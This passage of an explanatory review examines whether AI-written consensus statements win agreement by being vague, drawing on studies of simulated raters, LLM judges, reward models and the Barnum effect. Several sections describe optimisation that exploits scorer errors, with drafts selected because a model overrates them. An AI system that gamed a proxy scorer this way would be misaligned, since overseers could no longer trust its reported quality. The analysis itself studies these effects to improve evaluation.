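The vague statement has the higher rating among strangers and the smaller gap, so a council relying on these figures would buy the second system. Both figures are accurate, but neither shows how much of the agreement is support for a policy, because a liking for vagueness that everyone shares raises both averages and cancels out of the gap.

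The small gap partly follows from the vagueness, because a text without details contains little that could suit one group better than the public.

If the council recruits more strangers, it can measure the vague statement's one-point lead more precisely, but it learns no more about the cause. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 100 people rate each statement, the lead has a standard error of about 0.21. With 10,000 people per statement, the standard error falls to 0.02.

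The vague statement's lead is more misleading when the shared preference for vagueness is stronger. If people rate a statement 0.3 points higher just because it commits to little, the vague statement would still be ahead without that bonus. If the bonus is 1.5 points, the specific statement has more support for what it says.

### Students who wrote for support

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, studied how people write for approval. They asked 44 US university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign job applicants. Each student earned $10, and those whose policies won the most support earned another $50.

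The support was simulated. An AI had interviewed 90 US residents about both topics. Whenever a student submitted a draft, the language model GPT-4.1 read each interview transcript and predicted that person's support on a scale from 0 to 100. The student saw the predictions and could revise the draft as often as she liked.

Students in the treatment condition could also click on an interviewee and hear 60 to 90 seconds of recorded speech that explained the predicted position. Students in the control condition saw only how support was distributed, so they could tell that a change had lost them ten supporters but not why.

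Predicted support started near 50% in both conditions and ended at about 70–75%. Ravi and colleagues assessed quality separately, using the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to grade every draft on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (V) | 0: nonsense, or an attempt to trick the system | 1: a plausible policy statement |
| Specificity (S) | 0: a sentiment anyone could accept, such as "Hiring should be fair to everyone" | 3: several concrete details, often linked, such as an amount and who pays |
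| Justification (J) | 0: no reason | 2: at least one clear link from a reason to a conclusion |
| Perspective acknowledgment (P) | 0: one-sided | 1: mentions or accommodates a competing concern |

A specificity score of 1 means that the statement gives only a direction, such as raising the minimum wage, and a score of 2 means that it gives at least one concrete detail, such as raising it to $15. The composite score is

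$$Q = \frac{V}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3} + \frac{J}{2} + P\right).$$

An invalid statement therefore scores zero, and the other three dimensions have equal weight. The researchers averaged each student's scores over all her drafts and compared the two conditions:

| | Heard people's reasons | Saw only support | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.053 |
| Validity (0–1) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.543 |
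| Specificity (0–3) | 1.68 | 1.57 | 0.635 |
| Justification (0–2) | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.618 |
| Perspective acknowledgment (0–1) | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.003 |

Control students' drafts won as much support as the others' but scored lower on quality, although the difference in the composite score narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Of the score's components, only acknowledgment of other perspectives differed reliably. Based on the averages, acknowledgment accounts for nearly four-fifths of the difference in the composite and specificity for about a tenth.

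The composite is therefore a poor measure of vagueness. A demand for 20 mph limits near every school, with cameras and a deadline, would probably score 3 for specificity and 0 for justification and acknowledgment, for a composite of 0.33. "Speed limits should keep everyone safe, suit local conditions and be fair to drivers" would score 0 for specificity. But a grader could well give it the point for acknowledging a competing concern, because it mentions drivers, and its composite would also be 0.33. Anyone using this rubric to look for vagueness should read the specificity score on its own.

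The model's specificity scores agreed closely with those of two human coders (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, that figure comes from the 12 statements the coders had used to revise the rubric, so agreement on new statements may be lower.

### Masking the meaning

In interviews afterwards, a control student described trying to sound neutral by adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". One student said they tried less to consider different points of view than to "convolute the statement". Students who heard people's reasons also noticed how much wording mattered, and one concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

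These remarks suggest that someone who sees only scores may discover vagueness as a strategy. The selection step of a consensus system also compares scores, so it could favour vague drafts without anyone intending it. But only 12 students gave interviews, and the remark about masking came from one of them.

The experiment can't show whether real people like vague policies, because the interviewees never rated the students' drafts. The researchers compared the model's predictions with the positions interviewees had reported on two proposals, and found an average accuracy of 82%. But the students' drafts differed from those proposals, and students who kept whatever raised the score may have found drafts that the model overrated.

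The researchers compared students who heard reasons with students who didn't, and the two groups' drafts were almost equally specific. They didn't compare vague drafts with specific ones. Since the platform saved every draft, they could check whether support tended to rise when the same student made her policy less specific, which would test more directly whether the simulation rewarded vagueness.

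The study is also small. If each condition had 22 students, it had 80% power only for large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in specificity. The average specificity of about 1.6 also suggests that many drafts took at least a direction, so the 70–75% support did not go only to empty slogans.

Specificity seems to have depended more on the topic than on the condition. On a scale from 0 to 100, treatment students averaged 67.9 on the minimum wage and 44.0 on hiring, while control students averaged 61.9 and 41.7. A minimum wage policy almost has to include a number, which a hiring policy can easily leave out. Familiarity and tiredness may also have contributed, because everyone wrote about the minimum wage first.

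### A description that fits everyone

Psychologists have much older evidence that real people approve of general texts. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and promised each of them a personality sketch. A week later, each student received a sheet with her own name and the same 13 sentences, most of which came from an astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

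The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.26. The students also marked each of its 13 sentences as true, false or uncertain. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, but only two of the 39 accepted every sentence. At least 14 students therefore rated the sketch perfect even though they had rejected or doubted part of it.

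Forer concluded that a client's approval doesn't validate a personality test if the description would fit almost anyone. He called this kind of confirmation personal validation, and thought it was more misleading when people judged a whole description than when they judged its sentences one at a time.

The sketch used none of the 39 students' answers, so they were all like excluded participants who believed their answers had been used. Comparing included and excluded students would have shown a holdout gap of zero and very high ratings. Both results would have reassured a researcher checking only for overfitting, but the zero gap would have worried one checking whether the sketch responded to its inputs, as Bakker and colleagues did with consensus statements.

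Dickson and Kelly (1985) review the many later replications of the experiment in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. The effect is named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose formula for success was to have a little something for everybody. In one replication with 74 people, 74% to 90% rated a general profile as good or excellent, depending on which kind of test had supposedly produced it.

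The review gives several reasons why people accept such profiles, and each has a counterpart in a consensus statement:

- **The sentence is true of most people.** Nearly everyone is sometimes self-critical, and nearly everyone wants safe roads.
- **Readers supply their own meaning.** Two people can agree that limits should "suit local conditions" while one imagines lower limits and the other higher ones.
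- **The sentence is flattering.** People accept favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones. "We all care about our children's safety" may benefit in the same way.

According to Dickson and Kelly, people who accept these profiles aren't necessarily gullible. The sentences often fit, and readers usually have nothing to compare them with. Someone who rates a single consensus statement is in the same position. She can honestly agree that roads should be safe, and she may not think about what the statement leaves out unless she sees a more specific draft.

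The review also describes how clinicians may receive more praise for general interpretations than for accurate and specific ones, and so learn to write more general interpretations. A reward model trained on people's ratings could train a writing system to do the same, though these experiments don't show that this has happened.

### The wording of the question

Some of the experiments suggest that outsiders may be less inclined than group members to accept general statements. People told that a profile was specifically for them usually rated it as more accurate than people told that the same profile was true of people in general. The excluded participants in Bakker and colleagues' study believed the system had used their opinions, so they may have shown some of this effect. New participants who know that a statement came from another group have less reason to see themselves in it.

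Whether people detect vagueness also depends on what they are asked. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene that the review discusses, people rated general profiles as more accurate than genuine results from an established personality test, but also as less individual. They could recognise generic profiles when asked about this directly, but asking only about accuracy would have made those profiles look better than the genuine results.

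On this evidence, a person may notice that a text is general and still approve of it. A high endorsement rating from an outsider therefore doesn't prove that she missed the vagueness. She may have noticed it but had no way to report it, because she was asked only whether she agreed.

None of these numbers can predict how people will rate consensus statements, because a personality sketch describes its reader, while a consensus statement is usually about what should happen. Accepting a flattering description does the reader no harm, but someone who accepts a vague policy may end up with a speed limit she dislikes. Elections provide more relevant evidence, because voters have to consider what a vague promise might lead to.

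### Do voters mind vague candidates?

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, ran survey experiments that varied how precisely candidates stated their positions. On average, imprecision did not repel voters, and it may have attracted them. In contests without party labels, voters with neutral or positive attitudes to risk tended to welcome it. Risk-averse people are therefore the most likely to dislike ambiguity.

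Attitudes to risk can affect whether people prefer a vague promise. For example, a resident wants a 20 mph limit. One candidate promises 30 mph, and the other promises a limit that suits local conditions, which she thinks is equally likely to mean 20 or 40. Both promises are, on average, 10 mph from what she wants. If the risk of 40 worries her a lot, she will prefer the certain 30. If she is neutral about risk, she will be indifferent. If she instead assumes that "local conditions" means her own quiet street, she will expect 20 and prefer the vague candidate.

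Ambiguity doesn't always help politicians. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None* reports a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear healthcare position during her run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two of her main rivals. It put her at a disadvantage to Elizabeth Warren among some participants, and made people view her less favourably relative to Donald Trump. Cahill, who studied how voters respond to ambiguity in US House elections, likewise advises politicians to be clear and consistent.

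These findings fit with those of *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, in which highly ambiguous collective statements failed to win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. Outsiders may share participants' preference for vagueness, but this isn't a general rule, and the strength of the preference probably depends on the topic and the audience. A statement that strangers rate highly isn't necessarily vague.

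The electoral studies may also overstate how much outsiders will penalize a vague consensus statement. Voters know the winner will have to turn a vague promise into a decision. Participants in a consensus study usually know nothing will happen after they submit their ratings, so even a person who hates risk has little reason to worry about what "suit local conditions" might lead to. Fresh participants might be more critical if a council told them it would act on the statement and let officials decide the details.

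### Do external judges escape the problem?

In principle, an external judge can agree with a vague statement and still give it a low mark. In the Habermas Machine study, third-party judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. This is some evidence that the machine did not gain its higher endorsement by writing bland statements.

That finding is evidence only that the machine's statements are less bland than those of motivated amateurs. If the amateurs' statements were vague, the machine's could be better and still commit to very little. A text can also be informative about a group without being specific about policy. A judge could learn a good deal about the members from "Some of us worry about children's safety and others about journey times", but the council could not act on it.

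Bakker and colleagues warn that people may use "quality" as a proxy for agreement. If judges do this too, a vague statement has an advantage because nearly every judge agrees with it, whatever their politics. Recruiting judges from both sides of an issue would balance their biases for and against a specific policy, but it would not remove a shared bias toward vague statements.

The same confusion could affect training. Bakker and colleagues trained their writing model only on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They did not filter by agreement, because they wanted to keep a range of positions. To the extent that quality ratings reflected agreement, the filter would still have favoured agreeable positions. The exclusion experiment limits this worry, since leaving out a person's opinion lowered agreement much more than perceived quality. But a statement that nearly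 everyone finds agreeable would get a high rating on both, and the experiment can't separate the two in that case.

Judges are more likely to detect vagueness if researchers define it for them. On the specificity scale in *Agora*, a sentiment that anyone could accept scores 0, even if the judge accepts it herself.

### In defence of general wording

General wording can also be an achievement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can still live and make law together because they don't have to agree on everything at once. For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if some think nature has value in itself and others want to preserve it for human use. Leaving out their reasons lets them cooperate without anyone having to give up a deeply held belief.

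Agreements can be incomplete in two ways. In the endangered species example, people agree on what to do but not on why. People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires, as when a constitution's drafters guarantee free speech and leave later courts to decide which speech is protected. Sunstein recognised both kinds but was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes.

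Only the second kind supports vague consensus statements. If five residents accept a 20 mph zone near a school, one to protect children, another to reduce noise and a third because she hopes it will raise house prices, their agreement is specific about what the council should do and leaves out only the reasons. Under the rubric in *Agora*, such a statement could lose a third of the marks for giving no justification, even though leaving out the reasons may be what made the agreement possible.

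The constitutional example supports general wording when someone is responsible for interpreting it, a condition that many consensus statements don't meet. People who guarantee free speech know that courts will interpret the guarantee, and they have some idea of how those courts work. A statement that speed limits should be fair works in a similar way if the residents trust a council committee to fill in the details and can challenge its decisions. If nobody is responsible for filling in the details, the general wording only postpones the dispute.

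Tessler and colleagues also offer the defence that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement they regard as settled. Suppose a group writes: "We all want fewer accidents near schools. Three of us support a 20 mph limit there, and two think it would only move the traffic elsewhere." All five could rate this highly without supporting the same policy. The statement isn't vague either. It makes no recommendation about the limit, but it contradicts any claim that the group was united, and a judge who has read the opinions can check its accuracy.

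In that case, high endorsement shows that the members recognise the description, not that they support a course of action. A fresh participant can say whether her own view appears in the statement, but she can't tell from the statement alone whether three members or only two supported the lower limit.

### The charge that such consensus is an illusion

Critics doubt that wording everyone accepts has much to do with democratic agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the Habermas Machine reduces deliberation to optimising language. He asks whether its participants came to understand opposing views or the machine only found "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". The study measured agreement and endorsement, and Sætra objects that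 it did not measure trust, mutual respect or empathy.

He also worries that people who see a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. If he is right, vagueness would be harder to detect, because both members and strangers might judge a bland text too generously. Researchers could test this by telling half the raters that a person wrote the statement.

The anthropologist Janet Connor makes a related charge against Polis, an online platform that several governments have used for public consultations. Participants write comments of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's comments. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the comments with the most support in each group. Connor (2026) reports in *Computing consensus* that a Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial. The association's leader could see no substantive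 connection between the comments the software had identified as consensus.

Connor also criticises experiments in which the platform's developers asked the language model Claude to write consensus statements. They used comments from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area. The model summarised the comments, then used its summaries to write new comments that were likely to win consensus. Connor thinks this approach risks producing "illusions of consensus", meaning generic statements that look like agreement but have lost their connection to the people and conflicts behind them.

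The developers thought that votes on the new comments could help them check the model's summaries, but this check has the same blind spot. If the model misread the residents' complaints and wrote "Our community should be a good place for families", most people would still vote to agree, and their votes would appear to confirm a wrong summary. Votes on a comment that proposed a bus route on a named street would be a better check, because residents who had asked for something else could vote against it.

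Neither critic measured how vague the statements were. Connor used media coverage, consultation data and the developers' talks, interviews and papers. These can show how the developers think about consensus, but not how often a model writes empty statements. Sætra's objection would apply equally to a precise and workable policy that people reached without speaking to each other.

The disagreement with Sunstein is mainly about what a consensus statement is for. If its purpose is to settle what a council should do, people can leave their reasons unresolved, and a statement that helps them do so has succeeded. If its purpose is to help people understand each other, they should discuss those unresolved reasons. A vague statement can fail at both, since it may give the council nothing to act on and hide what the members disagree about.

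*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes requiring every draft to include a "tension" line that names the value conflicts the group has not resolved. The proposal is part of a design for future systems, and the paper does not test it on participants. The line might well lower endorsement by reminding people of what they dislike in each other's positions, so a system that selected drafts for endorsement alone would tend to leave it out.

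### When is a general statement legitimate?

The same vague sentence can be a fair result for one group and a poor one for another. Suppose two groups of five both rate "Children should be safe on their way to school" at 6. They also rate a specific draft: "The council should build a crossing outside every school this year." These ratings are invented:

| Group | Ratings of the specific draft | Average | Lowest |
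|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.4 | 5 |
| B | 7, 6, 5, 2, 2 | 4.4 | 2 |

On this scale, a 5 means "somewhat agree". Everyone in group A could accept the crossings, but the vague statement has a higher average and a higher minimum rating, and it wins a head-to-head majority vote. A system that chose between them by any of these rules would gain 0.6 points of endorsement but lose a policy that all five members accept, so the statement's generality is a defect for group A.

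In group B, two members reject the crossings. If they would also reject every other specific proposal, the vague statement is a legitimate result, because it is the most the group can honestly say together. But one rejected draft doesn't show that they would reject the others. The group might accept crossings at the three busiest schools, and a system that never proposed this would have stopped too early.

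Both groups give the vague statement the same ratings, and strangers might also give it a 6 in both cases. Telling the groups apart requires the members' ratings of more specific alternatives. Neither a holdout gap nor a general judgement of quality provides those ratings.

Even in group B, the council can report only that the residents agree that children's safety is important. If it cites their average rating of 6 as support for building crossings, it counts two people who rejected the crossings as supporters.

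## Can a language model stand in for held-out people or judges?

Recruiting strangers to rate statements takes time and money. A simulated rater, a language model that predicts or replaces a human rating, can rate a statement in seconds and score as many drafts as a designer likes. Some methods need a score for every half-written sentence, so they could not use human raters.

A language model might replace a held-out participant by predicting how that person would rate a statement, or an external judge by assessing whether the statement is clear, specific or fair. Researchers can test the predictions against the person's own ratings, but to test the assessments they need careful human judges for comparison.

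### How well GPT-4o predicts a person's rating

GPT-4o's predictions of withheld ratings in the abortion study were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a scale from 0 to 6. Fish and colleagues gave the model a survey that the participant had partly filled in, with her reasons for her other ratings, and asked it to continue. Each prediction was the average of the seven possible answers, weighted by the probability that GPT-4o gave each one. If it gave 4 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the prediction was 4.3.

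The researchers' procedure depends only on the order of the ratings, so they also checked how often GPT-4o put two different ratings in the right order:

| Pairs compared | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 86.7% |
| Two people, same statement | 83.3% |
| Same person, two statements | 87.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Errors were rare when the real ratings were more than one level apart.

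GPT-4o's score on pairs in which two people rate the same statement shows that it wasn't using only the statements' popularity. If it were, it would predict the same rating from everyone and score 50% on these pairs. This comparison also matters most for a holdout gap, which compares different people's ratings of the same text. A predictor that used only popularity would always predict a gap of zero.

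Similarly, the figure for the same person rules out a predictor based only on who tends to give high ratings. Fish and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o captures how a particular person reacts to a particular statement. The two figures don't prove this, because a predictor that added a statement's popularity to a person's tendency to rate highly could beat 50% on both. But it could never predict that one person prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. Such reversals are common on abortion, so this predictor would probably do much worse than GPT-4o did. Counting the reversals that GPT-4o predicted correctly would show whether the conclusion is right.

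The test conditions were favourable to the predictor because participants took a median of 26 minutes to write their answers, whereas those in Bakker and colleagues' study had five minutes. The predictor also needs a person's own words, so researchers still have to recruit people and ask what they think, though they don't have to ask them to rate statements.

Fish and colleagues then used the same predictor to evaluate their drafting method. For 1,000 random groups of four participants, they compared GPT-4o's drafts with the members' own statements by the lowest predicted rating in the group. A single draft beat all four members' statements 61.1% of the time, and the best of four drafts did so 79.0% of the time. If the drafts were no better than the members' statements, these figures would be 20% and 50%, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. They also used the predictor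 both to pick the best draft and to score it, so its errors may have contributed to the 79%. The fresh participants who later rated the final slate did not rate these drafts.

### A small trained model against a large prompted one

Tessler and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question and a person's opinion, and tried two ways of prompting it to rank the candidate statements as that person would. Gemini predicted individual rankings better than chance, but significantly worse than the Habermas Machine's reward model, which has only 1.4 billion parameters. The same was true for predicting the outcome when the rankings were combined in an election.

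Both models are now several generations old. A current model might do better from a prompt alone, but researchers would have to check it against real rankings.

A trained reward model can't serve as a held-out test of the system that uses it, however accurate it is. The system picks the winning statement by the model's scores, so the winner's score includes any errors that helped that statement win.

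### PROSE and its second prompt

PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine, comes from Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. It writes a slate of statements, within a total word limit, from any text that people have already produced. The researchers tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green. GPT-4o wrote and scored the statements.

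While building it, Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. They give no figures, but the observation suggests that simulated raters may share people's liking for vagueness. PROSE has three defences against it. The drafting prompt demands a "VERY HIGH" level of detail. Statements must have at least ten words, or eight for Bowling Green, until the procedure reaches its lowest approval level. And GPT-4o gives each statement two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement (A) and one for specificity (S), which PROSE combines as

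$$u = A - \frac{6-S}{5}.$$

The penalty for a complete lack of detail is therefore only one point, although users can change its weight. Suppose a resident fully agrees (A = 6) with the vague statement "speed limits should keep everyone safe, suit local conditions and be fair to drivers" (S = 1). It scores 5.0, while a detailed proposal with A = 5 and S = 5 scores 4.8. The vague statement also passes the minimum length, with 14 words. Doubling the weight of the penalty would reverse the ranking, with the vague statement scoring 4.0 and the detailed proposal 4.6.

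PROSE also defines specificity as the share of a user's own details that appear in the statement, which differs from how much the statement rules out. The statement "Residents mentioned cameras, crossings and a 20 mph limit" could score highly for someone who had mentioned all three, even though it rules out no policy.

Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to evaluate the finished slates because, they say, having users rate them was infeasible for these datasets. They wrote a second prompt for this, since PROSE selects statements to maximise its own scores. The prompt asks GPT-4o to summarise the user's view, list what the statement omits or contradicts, and then give a score from 1 to 6. On this measure PROSE beat four other methods on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The researchers report improvements of 10% to 40%, but the smallest is about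 6%.

In one comparison, a slate scored well without using the opinions of the people it was meant to represent. GPT-4o wrote it without reading any of the reviews of a weight-loss drug, and it averaged 3.15, compared with 3.39 for PROSE (p = 0.053). The method of matching reviewers to statements favoured GPT-4o's slate, and using the same method for PROSE would typically have raised PROSE's average by around 15%.

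Boehmer and colleagues checked both prompts against real votes by 51 Bowling Green users. For each user, they took five comments she had voted for and five she had voted against. Each prompt gave the comments the user had voted for a higher average score for 84% of users. The gap between the two averages had a correlation of only 0.13 between the prompts, which they take as a sign that the prompts are relatively independent.

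The counts are less reassuring because the two prompts were often wrong about the same users. Both were right about 39 users, only one was right about another eight, and both were wrong about four. Each prompt was wrong about eight users in total, so half of its errors were shared with the other. If the errors were independent, both prompts would have been wrong about only one user on average. These numbers are small, but for checking a selected statement, whether the prompts make the same errors matters more than whether their scores match.

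### Scoring a statement by how likely its words are

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson (2025) use these probabilities to represent members' preferences in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of choices made in sequence). For each member, they prompt a model with that member's opinion and multiply the probabilities it gives the tokens in a draft to get the member's score. Their system then searches for the text that makes the lowest of the members' scores as high as possible.

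Blair and Larson (2026), in the published conference version, illustrate this with one member who wants solar power and another who wants nuclear power:

| What the text proposes | Score for the nuclear supporter | Score for the solar supporter | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy from a diverse portfolio | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Clean energy, with solar first | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Nuclear power | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
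| Waiting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rule picks the first text, which commits to less than the two proposals that name an energy source. The researchers note that a system choosing one token at a time may hedge by picking uninformative words, so they designed one of their search methods to look several tokens ahead.

The probabilities a language model assigns to statements are only loosely related to how much people agree with them. Blair and Larson tested this with 42 participants who had each rated five statements about abortion. The correlation between a statement's likelihood and the participant's rating rose as the model read more of the participant's opinion. Even with the whole opinion, it was no higher than about 0.4, which they call "somewhat low".

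No new people rated the final statements. The main measure was perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text, given a member's opinion. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, predicting each token was as hard as choosing among three equally likely ones. The researchers scored each statement by its highest perplexity for any member, so lower is better. Their best method was beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial texts at each step. On three questions from the Habermas Machine study, its statements averaged 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements. But the model that computed these scores, Llama 3.1 8B, had also written the beam-search statements and guided the search.

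This measure can miss that a statement contradicts some members' views. Two of the five members had answered yes when asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Beam search had the best average for the worst-off member on this question, 3.22, yet one of its published statements begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy."

This could happen because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a statement. The statement has about 45, most of them in ordinary phrases that are likely whatever the member thinks. Even if the word "not" had a probability of only 1% for a member who had answered yes, it would multiply the perplexity by just 100^(1/45), or about 1.11. A person who disagrees would give that word far more weight than the average does.

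A second experiment shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the evaluator. Gemma 2 9B wrote all the statements, and the researchers scored them by perplexity under Gemma and under Llama. They also had a third model, GPT-4.1, rank the statements from each member's point of view. These are the resulting places among six methods:

| Method | Gemma (the writer) | Llama | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
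| Best of 50 drafts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beam search | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Looking ahead three tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 4 | 2= | 2 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 5 | 2= | 4 |
| Habermas Machine procedure | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Both token-level searches did better under the writer's own model than under either of the others. Choosing among more drafts showed a similar pattern. Going from one draft to five improved the average perplexity from 18.6 to 9.8 under Gemma and from 11.9 to 7.7 under Llama. Going from five to 50 improved it to 7.4 under Gemma but only to 7.6 under Llama. Unlike the early gains, the later ones mostly did not carry over to Llama, as one would expect if the search had begun to select drafts that scored well because of Gemma's errors. The experiment used only five questions with three runs each, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

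### Habermolt's agents

On Habermolt, simulated raters take part in the deliberation itself. An AI agent interviews its user, stores a profile of her views, and later ranks statements on her behalf. When Low and colleagues compared methods, they had no new people rate the statements. Each user gets a weekly email about the agent action that a language model decides most needs her attention, and she can correct her agent's opinion or ranking at any time. These corrections come from included participants, so they can't replace ratings from held-out people.

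Another problem with simulated people in the platform's data is that they resemble each other. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles averaged 0.745, while those based on a new interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied.

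Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them may differ from the rest. But if simulated raters are as uniform as these simulated writers, they will understate disagreement. A holdout gap computed from their ratings would then tend to be too small, and adding more raters would not correct it.

### Do model judges favour general text or their own style?

There is less evidence about judging than about prediction. Model judges can apply a clear definition. In *Agora*, the model's specificity scores closely matched those of two human coders. On Habermolt, both judges found the statement from the "be specific" prompt the most usable for policymakers. By contrast, Boehmer and colleagues saw the preference for generic text when they asked models how much a user would agree. Like people, models may rate a vague statement highly when asked about agreement and lower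 when asked about detail.

It is harder to tell from these studies whether judges favour their own style. The original Habermas Machine's statements, written by Chinchilla, had a perplexity of 15.69 under Llama, compared with 9.67 for statements Llama wrote itself using a prompted version of the same procedure. Blair and Larson suggest that the use of a different model may explain the original's poor result. But the two versions also differ in other ways, and perplexity doesn't measure quality. Researchers could test for a style preference directly by having two models express the same position, then comparing a model judge's preferences with those of people.

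Neither Boehmer and colleagues nor Blair and Larson compared a model's scores for finished statements with people's ratings of the same statements. Their results can show that a particular model scores one method's statements higher, but not that a group or the public would prefer those statements.

### Why a judge from the writer's family is not independent

Models from one family usually share much of their training data and many training methods. If one model tends to write smooth, balanced sentences because its training rewarded them, a judge model with similar training is likely to reward them too.

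In the earlier example, a predictor whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 points overrated the best of 16 equally good drafts by about 0.9 points. If a model judge's errors have the same spread, the amount by which it overrates the winner depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the predictor's:

| Correlation of errors | Judge overrates the winner by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
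| 0.9 | 0.8 |

Asking the same judge 100 times removes random variation in its answers but not the shared error. Using a judge from another company may lower the correlation between the models' errors, but may not eliminate it, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Measuring this correlation requires human ratings, since two models that agree may both be right or both be wrong.

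### Correcting predictions with real ratings

Researchers can combine simulated and human ratings. Suppose thousands of residents have written opinions about speed limits. A model predicts how each of them would rate the winning statement, and a random sample of them rates it. For that sample, the researchers subtract the average predicted rating from the average real rating, then add the difference to the average prediction for all the residents. This corrects for the model's average error, whatever its cause.

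Researchers need fewer people when the model predicts ratings more accurately. In the abortion study, the mean absolute error was 0.93, which corresponds to an error standard deviation of about 1.2 points if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the real ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the sample could be about 40% smaller than without the model, or roughly 240 people instead of 390. The reduction would be smaller if the model predicted less accurately for statements that a system had selected, so the people in the sample need to rate the winning statement itself, not example statements like those on which Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o.

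## Which further tests would expose a vague statement?

Recruiting more raters, whether people or language models, doesn't expose a vague statement if they only have to say whether they agree with it. Researchers need to give raters a task that vagueness makes harder, or a choice that a vague statement can lose. There are at least six ways to do this:

| Test | Likely result if the statement is vague | Tried on consensus statements? |
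|---|---|---|
| Swap statements between groups | Members like another group's statement about as much as their own | Proposal |
| Match the statement to its source opinions | Outsiders can only guess | Proposal |
| Apply the statement to concrete cases | People disagree about what it requires, or agree that it rules nothing out | Yes, with simulated raters |
| Offer a more specific rival | Raters may choose the rival | Partly |
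| Turn the statement into a definite policy | Support falls | Proposal |
| Score specificity without seeing endorsement | The score is low | Partly |

The tests marked as proposals don't appear in any of the consensus studies described so far, though other researchers may have tried them.

### Could the statement belong to another group?

Suppose a group of parents and a group of delivery drivers each discuss speed limits, and a system writes a statement for each group. Both groups then rate both statements without knowing which is theirs. With invented ratings:

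| Raters | Parents' statement | Drivers' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Drivers | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Each group prefers its own statement by 0.5 points. If everyone gave the parents' statement an extra 0.4 points for being better written, the parents' preference would rise to 0.9 and the drivers' would fall to 0.1. The average would still be 0.5, so features that everyone likes equally don't affect it. If both statements were vague, the average would be close to zero.

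The average preference would also be close to zero if the two groups wanted the same thing, so researchers should pair groups that are known to disagree. Because the average describes the pair of statements, it can be large even when one statement is vague, if the groups react strongly to a specific one. The swap is therefore better for comparing systems that write many statements than for judging one text. It also rewards overfitting, since a phrase about delivery vans that pleases one member raises her group's preference for its own statement.

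In a related test, outsiders read a statement and four sets of opinions on the same question, then pick the set that the system used to write the statement. If 60 people guessed at random, about 15 would be right, and the chance of 22 or more being right would be about 3%. Forer's personality sketch would have failed this kind of test, because all 39 students received the same text.

But a statement can be easy to trace to its group without taking a position. "Some of us worry about children's safety and others about journey times" might point clearly to one group and still give the council nothing to act on. The statement on house prices that copied a member's opinion word for word would be the easiest to match, so a system optimised for this test might learn to copy members' opinions.

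### What would the statement require?

A more direct test is to ask people on opposing sides what the statement would mean in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* introduces a method for this called DELTA:

1. Researchers collect concrete cases, such as "The council keeps a 30 mph limit on a street beside a school."
2. Raters with different views answer two questions about each case: does the statement permit it, and does the statement prohibit it?
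3. The researchers code each rater's answers as 1 if the statement only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and 0.5 if she says yes to both or no to both.
4. They average these codes over all raters to get $\bar{x}$, and calculate disagreement on the case as $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$. This is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if the raters split evenly.
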